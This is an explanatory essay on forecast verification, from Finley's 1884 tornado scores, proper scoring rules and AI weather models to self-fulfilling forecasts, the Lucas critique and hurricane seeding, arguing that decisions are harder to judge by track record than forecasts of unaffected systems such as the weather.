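# Why decisions are harder to verify than predictions of a system they do not affect

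## How weather forecasts earn trust, from 1884 to today's AI models

People often have to decide whether to rely on an adviser whose reasoning they cannot follow. One approach is to record the adviser's predictions, compare them with what happened, and trust the adviser according to how accurate they were. Weather forecasting is the best-developed example of this approach. Meteorologists have compared forecasts with the actual weather since the nineteenth century, a practice they call forecast verification. In 2025 two leading forecasting centres relied on it when they brought new artificial intelligence (AI) models into daily use, although nobody can fully explain why those models work as well as they do.

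The approach works because a forecast does not change the weather, so one observed outcome is enough to check every rival forecast. But a decision affects what happens next, so nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the person acted differently. This makes it much harder to learn from results whether the decision was good.

The difference affects how far people could trust a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People might make such a system their delegate, giving it authority to act for them even though they could not assess its reasons. They would have to judge it mainly by its track record, the results of its past forecasts or decisions. A track record is most informative when it concerns an unaffected system, one whose outcome depends neither on the forecast nor on anything people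 do because of it. The weather over the next few days is very nearly unaffected in this sense, apart from deliberate attempts to change it, such as cloud seeding.

### The Finley affair

In March 1884, John P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. For each district and period, usually eight hours long, he stated whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He published three months of results that July. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the episode, pools these results into one table.

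| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured his success by the share of forecasts that came true. Over the whole table, that share was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Tornadoes were so rare that Finley lost more by his 72 false alarms than he gained by his 28 hits. His measure gave as much credit for correctly forecasting no tornado, which was nearly always easy, as for correctly forecasting a tornado, which was hard.

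Someone who never forecast a tornado would have missed all 51. Gilbert wanted a measure that showed this, and he began by estimating how many hits Finley could have had by luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect to hit about 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast or seen. He then divided the first result by the second, which gave 26.2 / 121.2, or 0.216. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero. Gilbert attributed the hits beyond luck to the forecaster's "skill", a word still used for how much better a forecast scores than a simple baseline.

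Others soon scored Finley's forecasts in different ways. The logician C. S. Peirce treated them as a mixture of infallible and random forecasts and solved for the infallible share. That share is the fraction of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the fraction of quiet occasions on which he raised an alarm: 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first attempt to put a money value on weather forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used another formula and got 0.142. A few years later the meteorologist Clayton argued that forecasts have value only to the extent that they beat predictions based on a place's known climate, a baseline that meteorologists still use and call climatology.

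Within a year, the same forecasts had received scores of 0.966, 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142. The critics disagreed about what deserved credit, and some of the counts were doubtful because, as Finley admitted, his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. But the critics could all work from the same table. Gilbert could give an exact score to a rival who had never issued a forecast, because the tornadoes of 1884 would have been the same whatever anybody had predicted.

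### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain conveys more than one who can only choose between "rain" and "no rain". The difficulty is that one dry day does not show the 70% to be wrong. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts. Write f for the forecast probability on a given occasion, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference over N occasions:

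BS = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Anna knows the climate of her town and announces 30% every day. Her squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry one, so her score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Ben studies the weather maps. He announces 60% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. He gets (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12, a lower and therefore better score.

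Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It rained on 30% of the days for which Anna announced 30%, and on 60% of the days for which Ben announced 60%, although in practice ten days would be far too few to establish calibration. Calibration alone would rate them equally, but Ben is more useful because he separates the wet days from the dry ones, a quality that forecasters call resolution. Against Anna's baseline, his skill is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or about 43%.

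Brier's score has another property, which concerns honesty. Suppose Ben believes that the chance of rain is p but considers announcing some other number f. The score he should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

He cannot change the last term. The term (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p, so he expects the best score by announcing what he believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack it. For example, Ben's employer might judge him by the absolute difference between f and o instead of the squared difference. If Ben then believed in a 70% chance of rain, he would expect an average error of 0.42 for announcing 70% and only 0.30 for announcing 100%, so he would do best to exaggerate.

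The proof assumes that p stays the same whatever Ben announces, which is true for rain. If his announcement could change the chance of the event, he might be able to improve his score by making the event easier to predict, and the formula would no longer guarantee an honest answer.

### Testing a model on old weather

Researchers can test a new forecasting model on past weather. They give it the state of the atmosphere on a past date, have it forecast the following days, and score the result against the archive. Meteorologists call this a hindcast. The archive is often ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines past observations with a physical model. With hindcasts, researchers can score a year of forecasts from a model built in 2026 without waiting a year. The test is fair because the weather of 2022 would have been the same even if the model had been running then and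 everyone had read its forecasts.

A hindcast can still mislead, because AI models learn from these same archives and a test on years in a model's training data would partly measure what the model had memorized. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, therefore tested four AI models on the weather of 2022, using versions whose training data ended between 2018 and 2021. They scored forecasts for 710 separate times, two a day for almost the whole year.

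The ranking of weather models can also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined some older forecasts for 2020, they found that the ranking could reverse if they switched only this dataset, between ERA5 and the starting fields of a leading physics-based model. Neither is an error-free observation of the atmosphere, so verifying weather forecasts involves some judgement. Anyone with the forecasts can easily check whether the choice matters by scoring them again on both datasets.

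### How AI weather models came into use

Conventional forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and make little or no direct use of the equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best conventional models, the Integrated Forecasting System. On 25 February 2025 the centre put an AI model, AIFS, into operation alongside it. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which produces a set of forecasts for the same period. The more these forecasts differ, the more uncertain the outlook.

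*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports tests of the model on all of 2023. For wind at 100 metres, its forecasts were about as good as those the physics-based model made one day closer to the target date. Results in operational use have been similar. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI models' errors are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based system's over the medium range, which runs to about 15 days. The AI models predict the positions of tropical cyclones much better but tend to underestimate their strength. Their advantage also varies by region. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), a study of wind forecasts, cites scorecards on which the AI ensemble does better than the physics-based one in the tropics and the northern extratropics but worse in the southern extratropics. ECMWF has kept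 the physics-based model, which has a finer grid and which ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes as indispensable for some purposes.

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and x is the temperature observed, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

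where the term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. In effect the formula adds up Brier scores for every threshold: the chance of staying below 20 degrees, below 21, and so on. It is a proper scoring rule too. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied it to temperature forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 25%, and a second AI model by 17%. Part of this advantage was easy to match, since a standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble gained 14%.

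Record heat is a harder test because a model that has learned only from the past might fail on weather hotter than any it has seen. Zhang and colleagues had reported that AI models underestimated how often records would fall and by how much. Wessel and colleagues attribute this result to the way the study compared the models. Each AI model produced a single number, in effect the average of the possible outcomes. Even the best possible forecast of this kind will be too low on days that researchers select because the heat turned out to be extreme. The physics-based forecast used for comparison was a single simulated run, which does not average the possible outcomes.

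The result changed when both the AI and physics-based forecasts were ensembles. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures of 2022 were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 was also better calibrated. Three days ahead, records were broken 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's implied. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI models' advantage for heat grew further beyond the old records, while their advantage for wind shrank. Both studies cover only 2022, so the question may still be open. Like the dispute over Finley's table, this one is about how to score forecasts of weather that none of the forecasters had influenced.

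The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) went through a similar process. Its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, recalls in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the centre and its partners thoroughly tested the AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), forecasters began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, and in 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models that guide its official forecasts. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's track forecasts were well ahead of those from every other individual model and level with the official forecast or slightly better, according to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency.

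A year later, conventional models at first had Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The centre's own blend did better on the storm's strength. One hurricane proves little either way, but the cases accumulate, and the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* pages list the individual errors of its official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

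None of this evidence required anyone to understand the models. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", says Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, in the story that KJZZ carried, and he says the same of the forecasts they get wrong. The developers can't fully explain their model's results either. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports three-day cyclone forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, in a test on storms of 2023 and 2024. How the model does this with data much coarser than specialists had thought necessary remains an open research question, according to the paper.

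Two cases at ECMWF show that such a record can miss a model's weaknesses. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when engineers fed the first version data from a planned upgrade of that system, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Its good scores had been evidence about how it performed with its usual inputs. The engineers retrained it on data that included the new kind, and ECMWF switched to the new version on 12 May 2026, the day the upgrade went live (ECMWF 2026). The same paper reports that the older model made the vertical air currents of the tropics too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Correcting this made the model more realistic but did not directly improve its verification scores. A model can evidently forecast well while getting part of the atmosphere wrong,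 and the usual scores may not reveal the error.

### What makes the record informative

Meteorologists can rely on models that they do not understand because their field meets several conditions:

1. The outcome is unaffected. Neither the forecast nor anyone's response to it changes the weather in question.
2. One outcome scores every rival, including models that did not yet exist and simple rules that nobody used, such as never forecasting a tornado.
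3. Results come within days, so a faulty model does not stay in use for years before anyone can notice.
4. Cases are many. Finley collected 2,803 in three months, and a global model now makes forecasts for thousands of places at once, though neighbouring places share much of their weather and do not count as separate tests.
5. The physics stays the same. The climate does change, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that hot records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. But air obeys the same laws in a warmer world, and that gives some reason to expect a well-tested model to go on working.

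A decision can fail all five. Suppose a town council has money for one flood project. An adviser with an excellent forecasting record recommends a levee, and a rival recommends buying the lowest-lying houses and demolishing them. The council builds the levee, and it holds when the river rises twelve years later.

The council got a good result, but it still does not know which adviser was right. The levee changed where the water went, so the council could not observe what would have happened under the other plan. Buying the houses might have cost less or spared a village downstream. Nobody can score the rival's advice against the observed flood the way Gilbert scored the rule of never forecasting a tornado. The council also waited twelve years for a single case. In the meantime, families may have built new houses behind the levee because they felt safe there, in which case the town will have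 changed before the next flood.

Some of these handicaps are matters of degree. A decision that recurs every day and shows its effects by evening would supply many cases quickly, and people might not change their behaviour in response. But each occasion would still show the result of only one action. Researchers can estimate the results of the other actions, for instance by choosing between actions at random and comparing averages, or by using old records to estimate how a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have performed. These estimates need assumptions or experiments that Gilbert did not need, because he only had to count.

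### When a warning changes the harm

Meteorologists also face this problem when they forecast impacts. A hazard forecast covers the rain, the wind or the path of a storm, while an impact forecast covers the resulting damage, injuries and deaths. An evacuation does not alter the rainfall, so the hazard forecast remains as easy to verify as before, even if a million people acted on it. But the evacuation can change the number of deaths, which makes the impact forecast harder to verify.

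Officials worried from the beginning about how warnings would affect people. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that General William B. Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. The scores that Finley's critics had devised could not show whether Hazen was right, because they measured how well Finley's forecasts matched the tornadoes, while Hazen was worried about how people would behave with and without forecasts.

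On 20 March 1948 a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. Five days later two Air Force weather officers, Robert Miller and Ernest Fawbush, noticed a very similar weather pattern and issued a tornado forecast for the base. The forecast was verified within hours, when a tornado struck that evening about 100 yards from the track of the first. The second tornado killed nobody and destroyed 35 aircraft, 82 fewer than the first. We can't tell how much of that difference was due to the forecast, because the two storms were separate and nobody knows what the second would have destroyed without a warning.

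The same difficulty is worse for forecasts of deaths. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a flood will kill someone in a riverside town. The authorities issue a warning, everyone leaves, the town floods and nobody dies. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. A colleague who gave a 0% chance gets a perfect score, although residents who believed that forecast would have stayed at home. The forecaster could instead have given a 90% chance of a death if nobody leaves. That describes the danger better, but it can't be scored because everyone left.

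## Public forecasts that change what they forecast, 1928 to 1976

A flood warning doesn't affect the rainfall, so a flood forecaster can at least check that. Economic forecasters have no such outcome to check, because prices, output and employment all depend on people's decisions, and people take forecasts into account when they decide.

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. He wrote the book during a stay at Harvard, whose Economic Service was looking for regular patterns in the business cycle. He objected partly that the data were too few and too mixed to support statistical conclusions, according to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020). But he also had an objection that would apply even with better data. According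 to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he held that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong.

Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, gives the example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* of people who hear in May that a boom will last until December. They try to sell before December, and their selling ends the boom early.

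Morgenstern used the story of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty as an example. Holmes is fleeing Moriarty on a train to Dover and can get off there or at an earlier stop. If he learns where Moriarty expects him to get off, he will choose the other stop, so any prediction of his choice that he hears about will be wrong.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) begins with an invented bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queues alarm others, who join them. Even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, so by the end of the next day the rumour has come true.

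Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He contrasted it with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet's orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true, as Morgenstern had feared.

He also saw that the person who predicted the collapse will point to it as proof of having been right all along. Suppose that person had given a 100% chance of failure on Wednesday morning, while an accountant who had studied the bank's books gave 0%. The first person would get a perfect Brier score and the accountant the worst possible one, although the accountant was right about the books.

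Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. Many white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took jobs with employers whose regular workers were on strike. The unionists could then cite this as support for their belief. Merton replied that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. Those industries offered some evidence of what happened under a different policy, which the unionists could not get by watching the results of their own. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, though, since the industries may have differed in other ways.

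### How a public forecast can still be correct

In 1954 two papers challenged the view that influence must spoil a forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the people concerned never hear, from public ones, which may change what they do. A correct private prediction may well turn out to be wrong if it is published, but some other number, if published instead, might come true once people have reacted to it.

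Let p be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f(p) be the outcome that follows when people hear it. The forecast is correct if

p = f(p).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The 1954 papers showed that at least one always exists if f is continuous, that is, if a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof uses the difference between the outcome f(p) and the forecast p. Because the outcome must lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there the forecast equals the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, which must touch the diagonal if the pencil is never lifted and stays inside the square. For several quantities at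 once, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

Suppose a pollster is forecasting a candidate's share of the vote, and voters react like this:

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.2(p − 0.5)

If the pollster forecasts a tie, the candidate gets 60%. Each additional point in the forecast lowers her vote by a fifth of a point, perhaps because some supporters think she is safe and stay at home. Suppose she would also get 60% if there were no forecast. The pollster's private prediction is then 60%, but if he publishes it, she gets 58%. To find a forecast that will still be correct after he publishes it, he solves p = 0.6 − 0.2(p − 0.5), which gives 1.2p = 0.7, or p = 58.3%.

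The reaction in this example is made up. Some voters may instead move towards whoever is ahead, and researchers disagree about how strong either effect is, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. The pollster could solve the equation only because he knew f. As Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and real forecasters may never learn it. (Much later, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, used machine learning to show how forecasters could find such predictions.)

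Trial and error sometimes leads to a correct forecast. If the pollster could repeat the election with the same voters, he might publish 60% and see 58%, then publish 58% and see 58.4%, then publish 58.4% and see 58.32%. Each error is a fifth of the one before. But suppose each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's share by 1.5 points instead of 0.2. A correct forecast would still exist, at 54%, but publishing 60% would produce 45%, publishing 45% would produce 67.5%, and the error would keep growing with each correction.

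It also matters whether the response to a prediction is continuous. Holmes must get off at one stop or the other, so his response jumps between them, and no prediction that names a stop can come true after he hears it. A large electorate usually avoids this problem because voters change their minds at different points. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a less obvious exception. In a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

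There may also be several correct forecasts. Let p be the forecast share of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose the share who actually do is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. If people hear that 10% will withdraw, about 3% do, and if they hear 90%, about 97% do. The function has fixed points at 0, 50% and 100%, so a forecaster who announces that none, half or all of the depositors will withdraw is exactly right.

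In this example, the bank's survival depends on which correct forecast people hear. The proof does not rank one correct forecast above another, and neither would any score based only on accuracy. Palacio-Vera adds that when people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even where a correct private prediction was impossible.

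### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists were using large statistical models of the economy to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate what would happen if the government changed its policy. The standard theory implied that a model good at short-term forecasting would also be reliable for judging policies.

The American economist Robert Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast well, but argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this did not make them reliable for judging new policies. Their equations described how people had behaved under past policies, and people's behaviour depends on what they expect. If a new policy changes their expectations, it can also change the behaviour the equations describe. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

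His best-known example concerns inflation. In past data, high inflation often went with high output and low unemployment, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Simulations with the major models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas showed how this could be wrong even if the relationship in the data was real. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but don't immediately know what is happening to prices in general. When a seller's price rises, demand for the product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which is not. The seller has to guess, so unexpected inflation leads sellers to produce more than they otherwise would. In simplified form,

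output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their product's relative price has risen, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market. This share equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

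Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θ is one half. Inflation has averaged 2% for many years, and people expect 2%. An economist who studies those years will find that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1, in percentage points. Then the government raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above trend, forecast from old data | Actual output above trend |
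|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, typical year | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Old policy, high-inflation year | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| New policy, first year | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| New policy, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The equation is right under the old policy and, at first, under the new one, while people still expect 2% inflation. But once they expect 6%, the extra output disappears. Lucas thought something like this had happened in the inflation of his own time, when Phillips curves roughly forecast the first phase but missed the later shift for the worse.

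A more erratic policy would also change the equation. If σ² tripled, θ would fall from one half to one quarter. Sellers would learn that a rise in their price usually means little, so the same surprise would raise output by half as much.

Forecasters could cope with such changes without understanding them by refitting their equations as new data came in and adjusting an equation's constant after a run of errors in one direction. Lucas argued that this was why the models could produce good short-term forecasts but meaningless results about long-run policy. The corrections come only after a shift has begun, but a government choosing a policy needs to know about the shift beforehand.

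The errors could be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit would encourage firms to buy equipment, assuming firms would expect the credit to be permanent. Firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy before it does. Lucas considered a credit that was typically unavailable for five years and then available for one. He calculated that introducing it would increase the capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as if they expected it to be permanent. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because his calculation left out delays in investment.

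Later tests found that some relationships change more readily than others. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British and American data going back to the nineteenth century. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, notably around the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard (1984) found that the change in US monetary policy of October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. An old equation may still hold for some time under a new policy, but its forecasting record under the old policy is not enough to show that it will.

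Lucas also applied his argument to whether economic policy should follow a fixed rule or be decided case by case. He accepted that, in theory, a person or group deciding case by case could do better than a fixed rule, but he thought data could not establish this, even in principle. People can learn a stable, publicly understood rule, and economists can then hope to estimate how they will respond to it. If decisions follow no announced pattern, outside observers cannot predict how people will respond. Lucas concluded that policymakers must take citizens into their confidence if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

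By 1976 it was clear that Morgenstern had overstated his case, because a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct. But a correct forecast is weaker evidence of the forecaster's understanding when the forecast can affect the outcome. Finley's tornado forecasts could not affect the weather, so when one came true, he had either understood something about the weather or been lucky. When a public forecast about a bank or an election comes true, it may have helped cause the result, and a table of forecasts and outcomes would not show whether it had.

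## Trying to change the weather, and the alternative nobody observed, 1946 to today

Unlike economic forecasters, who can affect the economy whether they want to or not, weather forecasters did not affect what they predicted. In 1946, Vincent Schaefer, a scientist at General Electric's laboratories, found a way to change clouds deliberately. Water droplets in a cloud often stay liquid well below 0°C. Schaefer discovered that dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) makes them freeze, and he realised that an aircraft could drop it into a real cloud, which became known as cloud seeding. Later experimenters mostly used silver iodide, whose crystals are similar to ice.

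Someone who seeds a cloud needs to know what the cloud would have done without seeding. Tribus (1970) noted in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that the field had been stuck from the beginning on the question "Would it have rained, anyway?"

### The hurricane that turned

In October 1947 a hurricane crossed Florida and headed northeast into the Atlantic. Project Cirrus, a joint effort of General Electric and the US military, chose it for the first attempt to modify a hurricane because it seemed to be moving away from land. On 13 October a B-17 bomber dropped 180 pounds of dry ice into the storm's outer clouds, about 415 miles east of Jacksonville.

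The next day the scientists had trouble finding the storm. According to NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, they eventually found its centre nearly 100 miles west of where they expected. The hurricane had turned 135 degrees to the left and was getting stronger. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia, where one person died. NOAA puts the damage in Georgia and South Carolina at $2 million, while Smithsonian Magazine gives $23 million.

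Irving Langmuir, the Nobel prizewinning chemist who had championed seeding at General Electric, announced that he was "99% sure" the dry ice had changed the storm's course. Photographs from a second aircraft showed some distortion of the clouds but were inconclusive, according to Earth's *Benchmarks*. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, asked three of his meteorologists to look for a hurricane that had followed a similar track without seeding, and they found one. There was also evidence that the 1947 storm had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. People in Georgia had threatened to sue, but the threats faded.

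The older hurricane showed that a storm could turn like this naturally, so Langmuir had no good reason to be 99% sure. But it did not rule out an effect of the dry ice on this storm. If nobody had seeded the hurricane, meteorologists would have treated its unexpected position as an ordinary forecasting error of 100 miles. After the seeding, the same error had two possible explanations, and nobody could repeat 13 October without the dry ice to find out which was right.

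### Project Stormfury

The US government tried again with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall cloud around the calm centre. The scientists hoped to use silver iodide to freeze water in the clouds just outside the eyewall. Freezing releases heat, which would make the surrounding air rise and strengthen those clouds until they formed a new, wider ring that replaced the old one. The winds should then slow, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms. Damage rises so steeply with wind speed that, according to NOAA, even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile.

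Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, including two days in 1961 that led to the project. On four of the eight days, the strongest winds fell by 10% to 30%. The table combines figures from *Project Stormfury* (U.S. Navy and NOAA, 1970), *Project Stormfury* (Weickmann, 1978) and *Almost Science Fiction* (Senesac).

| Hurricane | Date | Change in strongest winds | Explanation when winds did not fall |
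|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | 16 September 1961 | Down 9–14%, depending on height | |
| Esther | 17 September 1961 | No fall | Most canisters landed in the clear air of the eye |
| Beulah | 23 August 1963 | No fall | The silver iodide missed the suitable clouds |
| Beulah | 24 August 1963 | Down almost 20% | |
| Debbie | 18 August 1969 | Down 31% | |
| Debbie | 20 August 1969 | Down 15% (18% in some later accounts) | |
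| Ginger | 26 September 1971 | No clear effect | Unsuitable storm, too much silver iodide |
| Ginger | 28 September 1971 | No clear effect | Unsuitable storm, too much silver iodide |

Hurricane Debbie was the most encouraging case. Five jets seeded the storm at intervals of about two hours on 18 August and again on 20 August. The strongest winds fell from 182 to 126 km/h on the first day, recovered, and then fell from 183 to 156 km/h on the second. In the project's annual report, the U.S. Navy and NOAA wrote that the data strongly suggested success, but that the link to seeding "remains unproven" because hurricanes sometimes change this much by themselves.

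The team blamed the four disappointing days on poor execution or a poor choice of storm. Each explanation may have been reasonable, but if a fall in the wind counts as a success and anything else counts as a faulty test, the record can only look good. Finley could not remove false alarms from his table by deciding afterwards that the days had been unsuitable.

The seeding of Hurricane Ginger left much room for interpretation. Resources' *Hurricane modification* reports that R. Cecil Gentry, the project's director, said observations had revealed changes in the seeded clouds and in the structure of the storm. Weickmann, a cloud physicist at NOAA, concluded from the same experiments that the seeding had no effect. He also rejected the explanation that the crews had used too much silver iodide, because too much would have frozen all the available water and released all the available heat, which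 should have made the clouds grow.

He was sceptical about Debbie too. The low winds on 18 August came about five hours after the last seeding and more than twelve hours after the first, and he thought the silver iodide would have rained out or blown away by then. He and two colleagues had also estimated that, even under favourable assumptions, seeding would add only as much energy as the clouds released naturally in 31 seconds.

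The strongest evidence came from unseeded hurricanes, which researchers studied from the late 1970s by flying new aircraft into them. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarises what four of its scientists concluded in 1985. Hurricanes already contain plenty of ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide has little to freeze. The most intense hurricanes also frequently grow a new outer eyewall without seeding, after which the old one collapses and the winds drop. Stormfury's scientists had described this sequence correctly, but they had not known how often it happens naturally.

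### One storm, two possible outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for the problem that Stormfury faced. For a given storm, let Y(1) be the change in its strongest winds if a crew seeds it, and Y(0) the change if nobody does. These are the storm's potential outcomes. The effect of seeding on that storm is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

Let D be 1 if the crew seeds the storm and 0 if it does not. The change that people observe is then

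Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

One of the two terms is always zero, so an observer sees Y(1) or Y(0) but never both. The unobserved outcome is the counterfactual. Jerzy Neyman introduced this approach in 1923 for farm trials, where a plot can grow only one variety of a crop at a time. Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to studies without randomisation. In 1986 Paul Holland called the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same case the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

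If D stood for issuing one weather forecast instead of another, Y(1) and Y(0) would be equal, and one observation would give both.

Laboratory scientists often avoid the problem by assuming that two samples are alike or that one sample will behave tomorrow as it did today. They can heat one piece of copper and leave an identical piece alone. Hurricanes differ too much from one another for this, and even a single hurricane changes within days, as Debbie did between 18 and 20 August.

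Researchers can instead compare a group of seeded storms with a group of unseeded ones. The difference between the two averages has two parts. Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "among storms where",

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + {E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]}.

The term after the equals sign is the average effect of seeding on the seeded storms, the quantity the researchers want to estimate. The part in curly brackets is the difference that would have existed between the groups without seeding. In Stormfury this difference could have been large, because the team looked for intense hurricanes with well-formed eyes. Intense hurricanes often replace their eyewalls naturally, so Stormfury's targets might have weakened more than other storms even without seeding.

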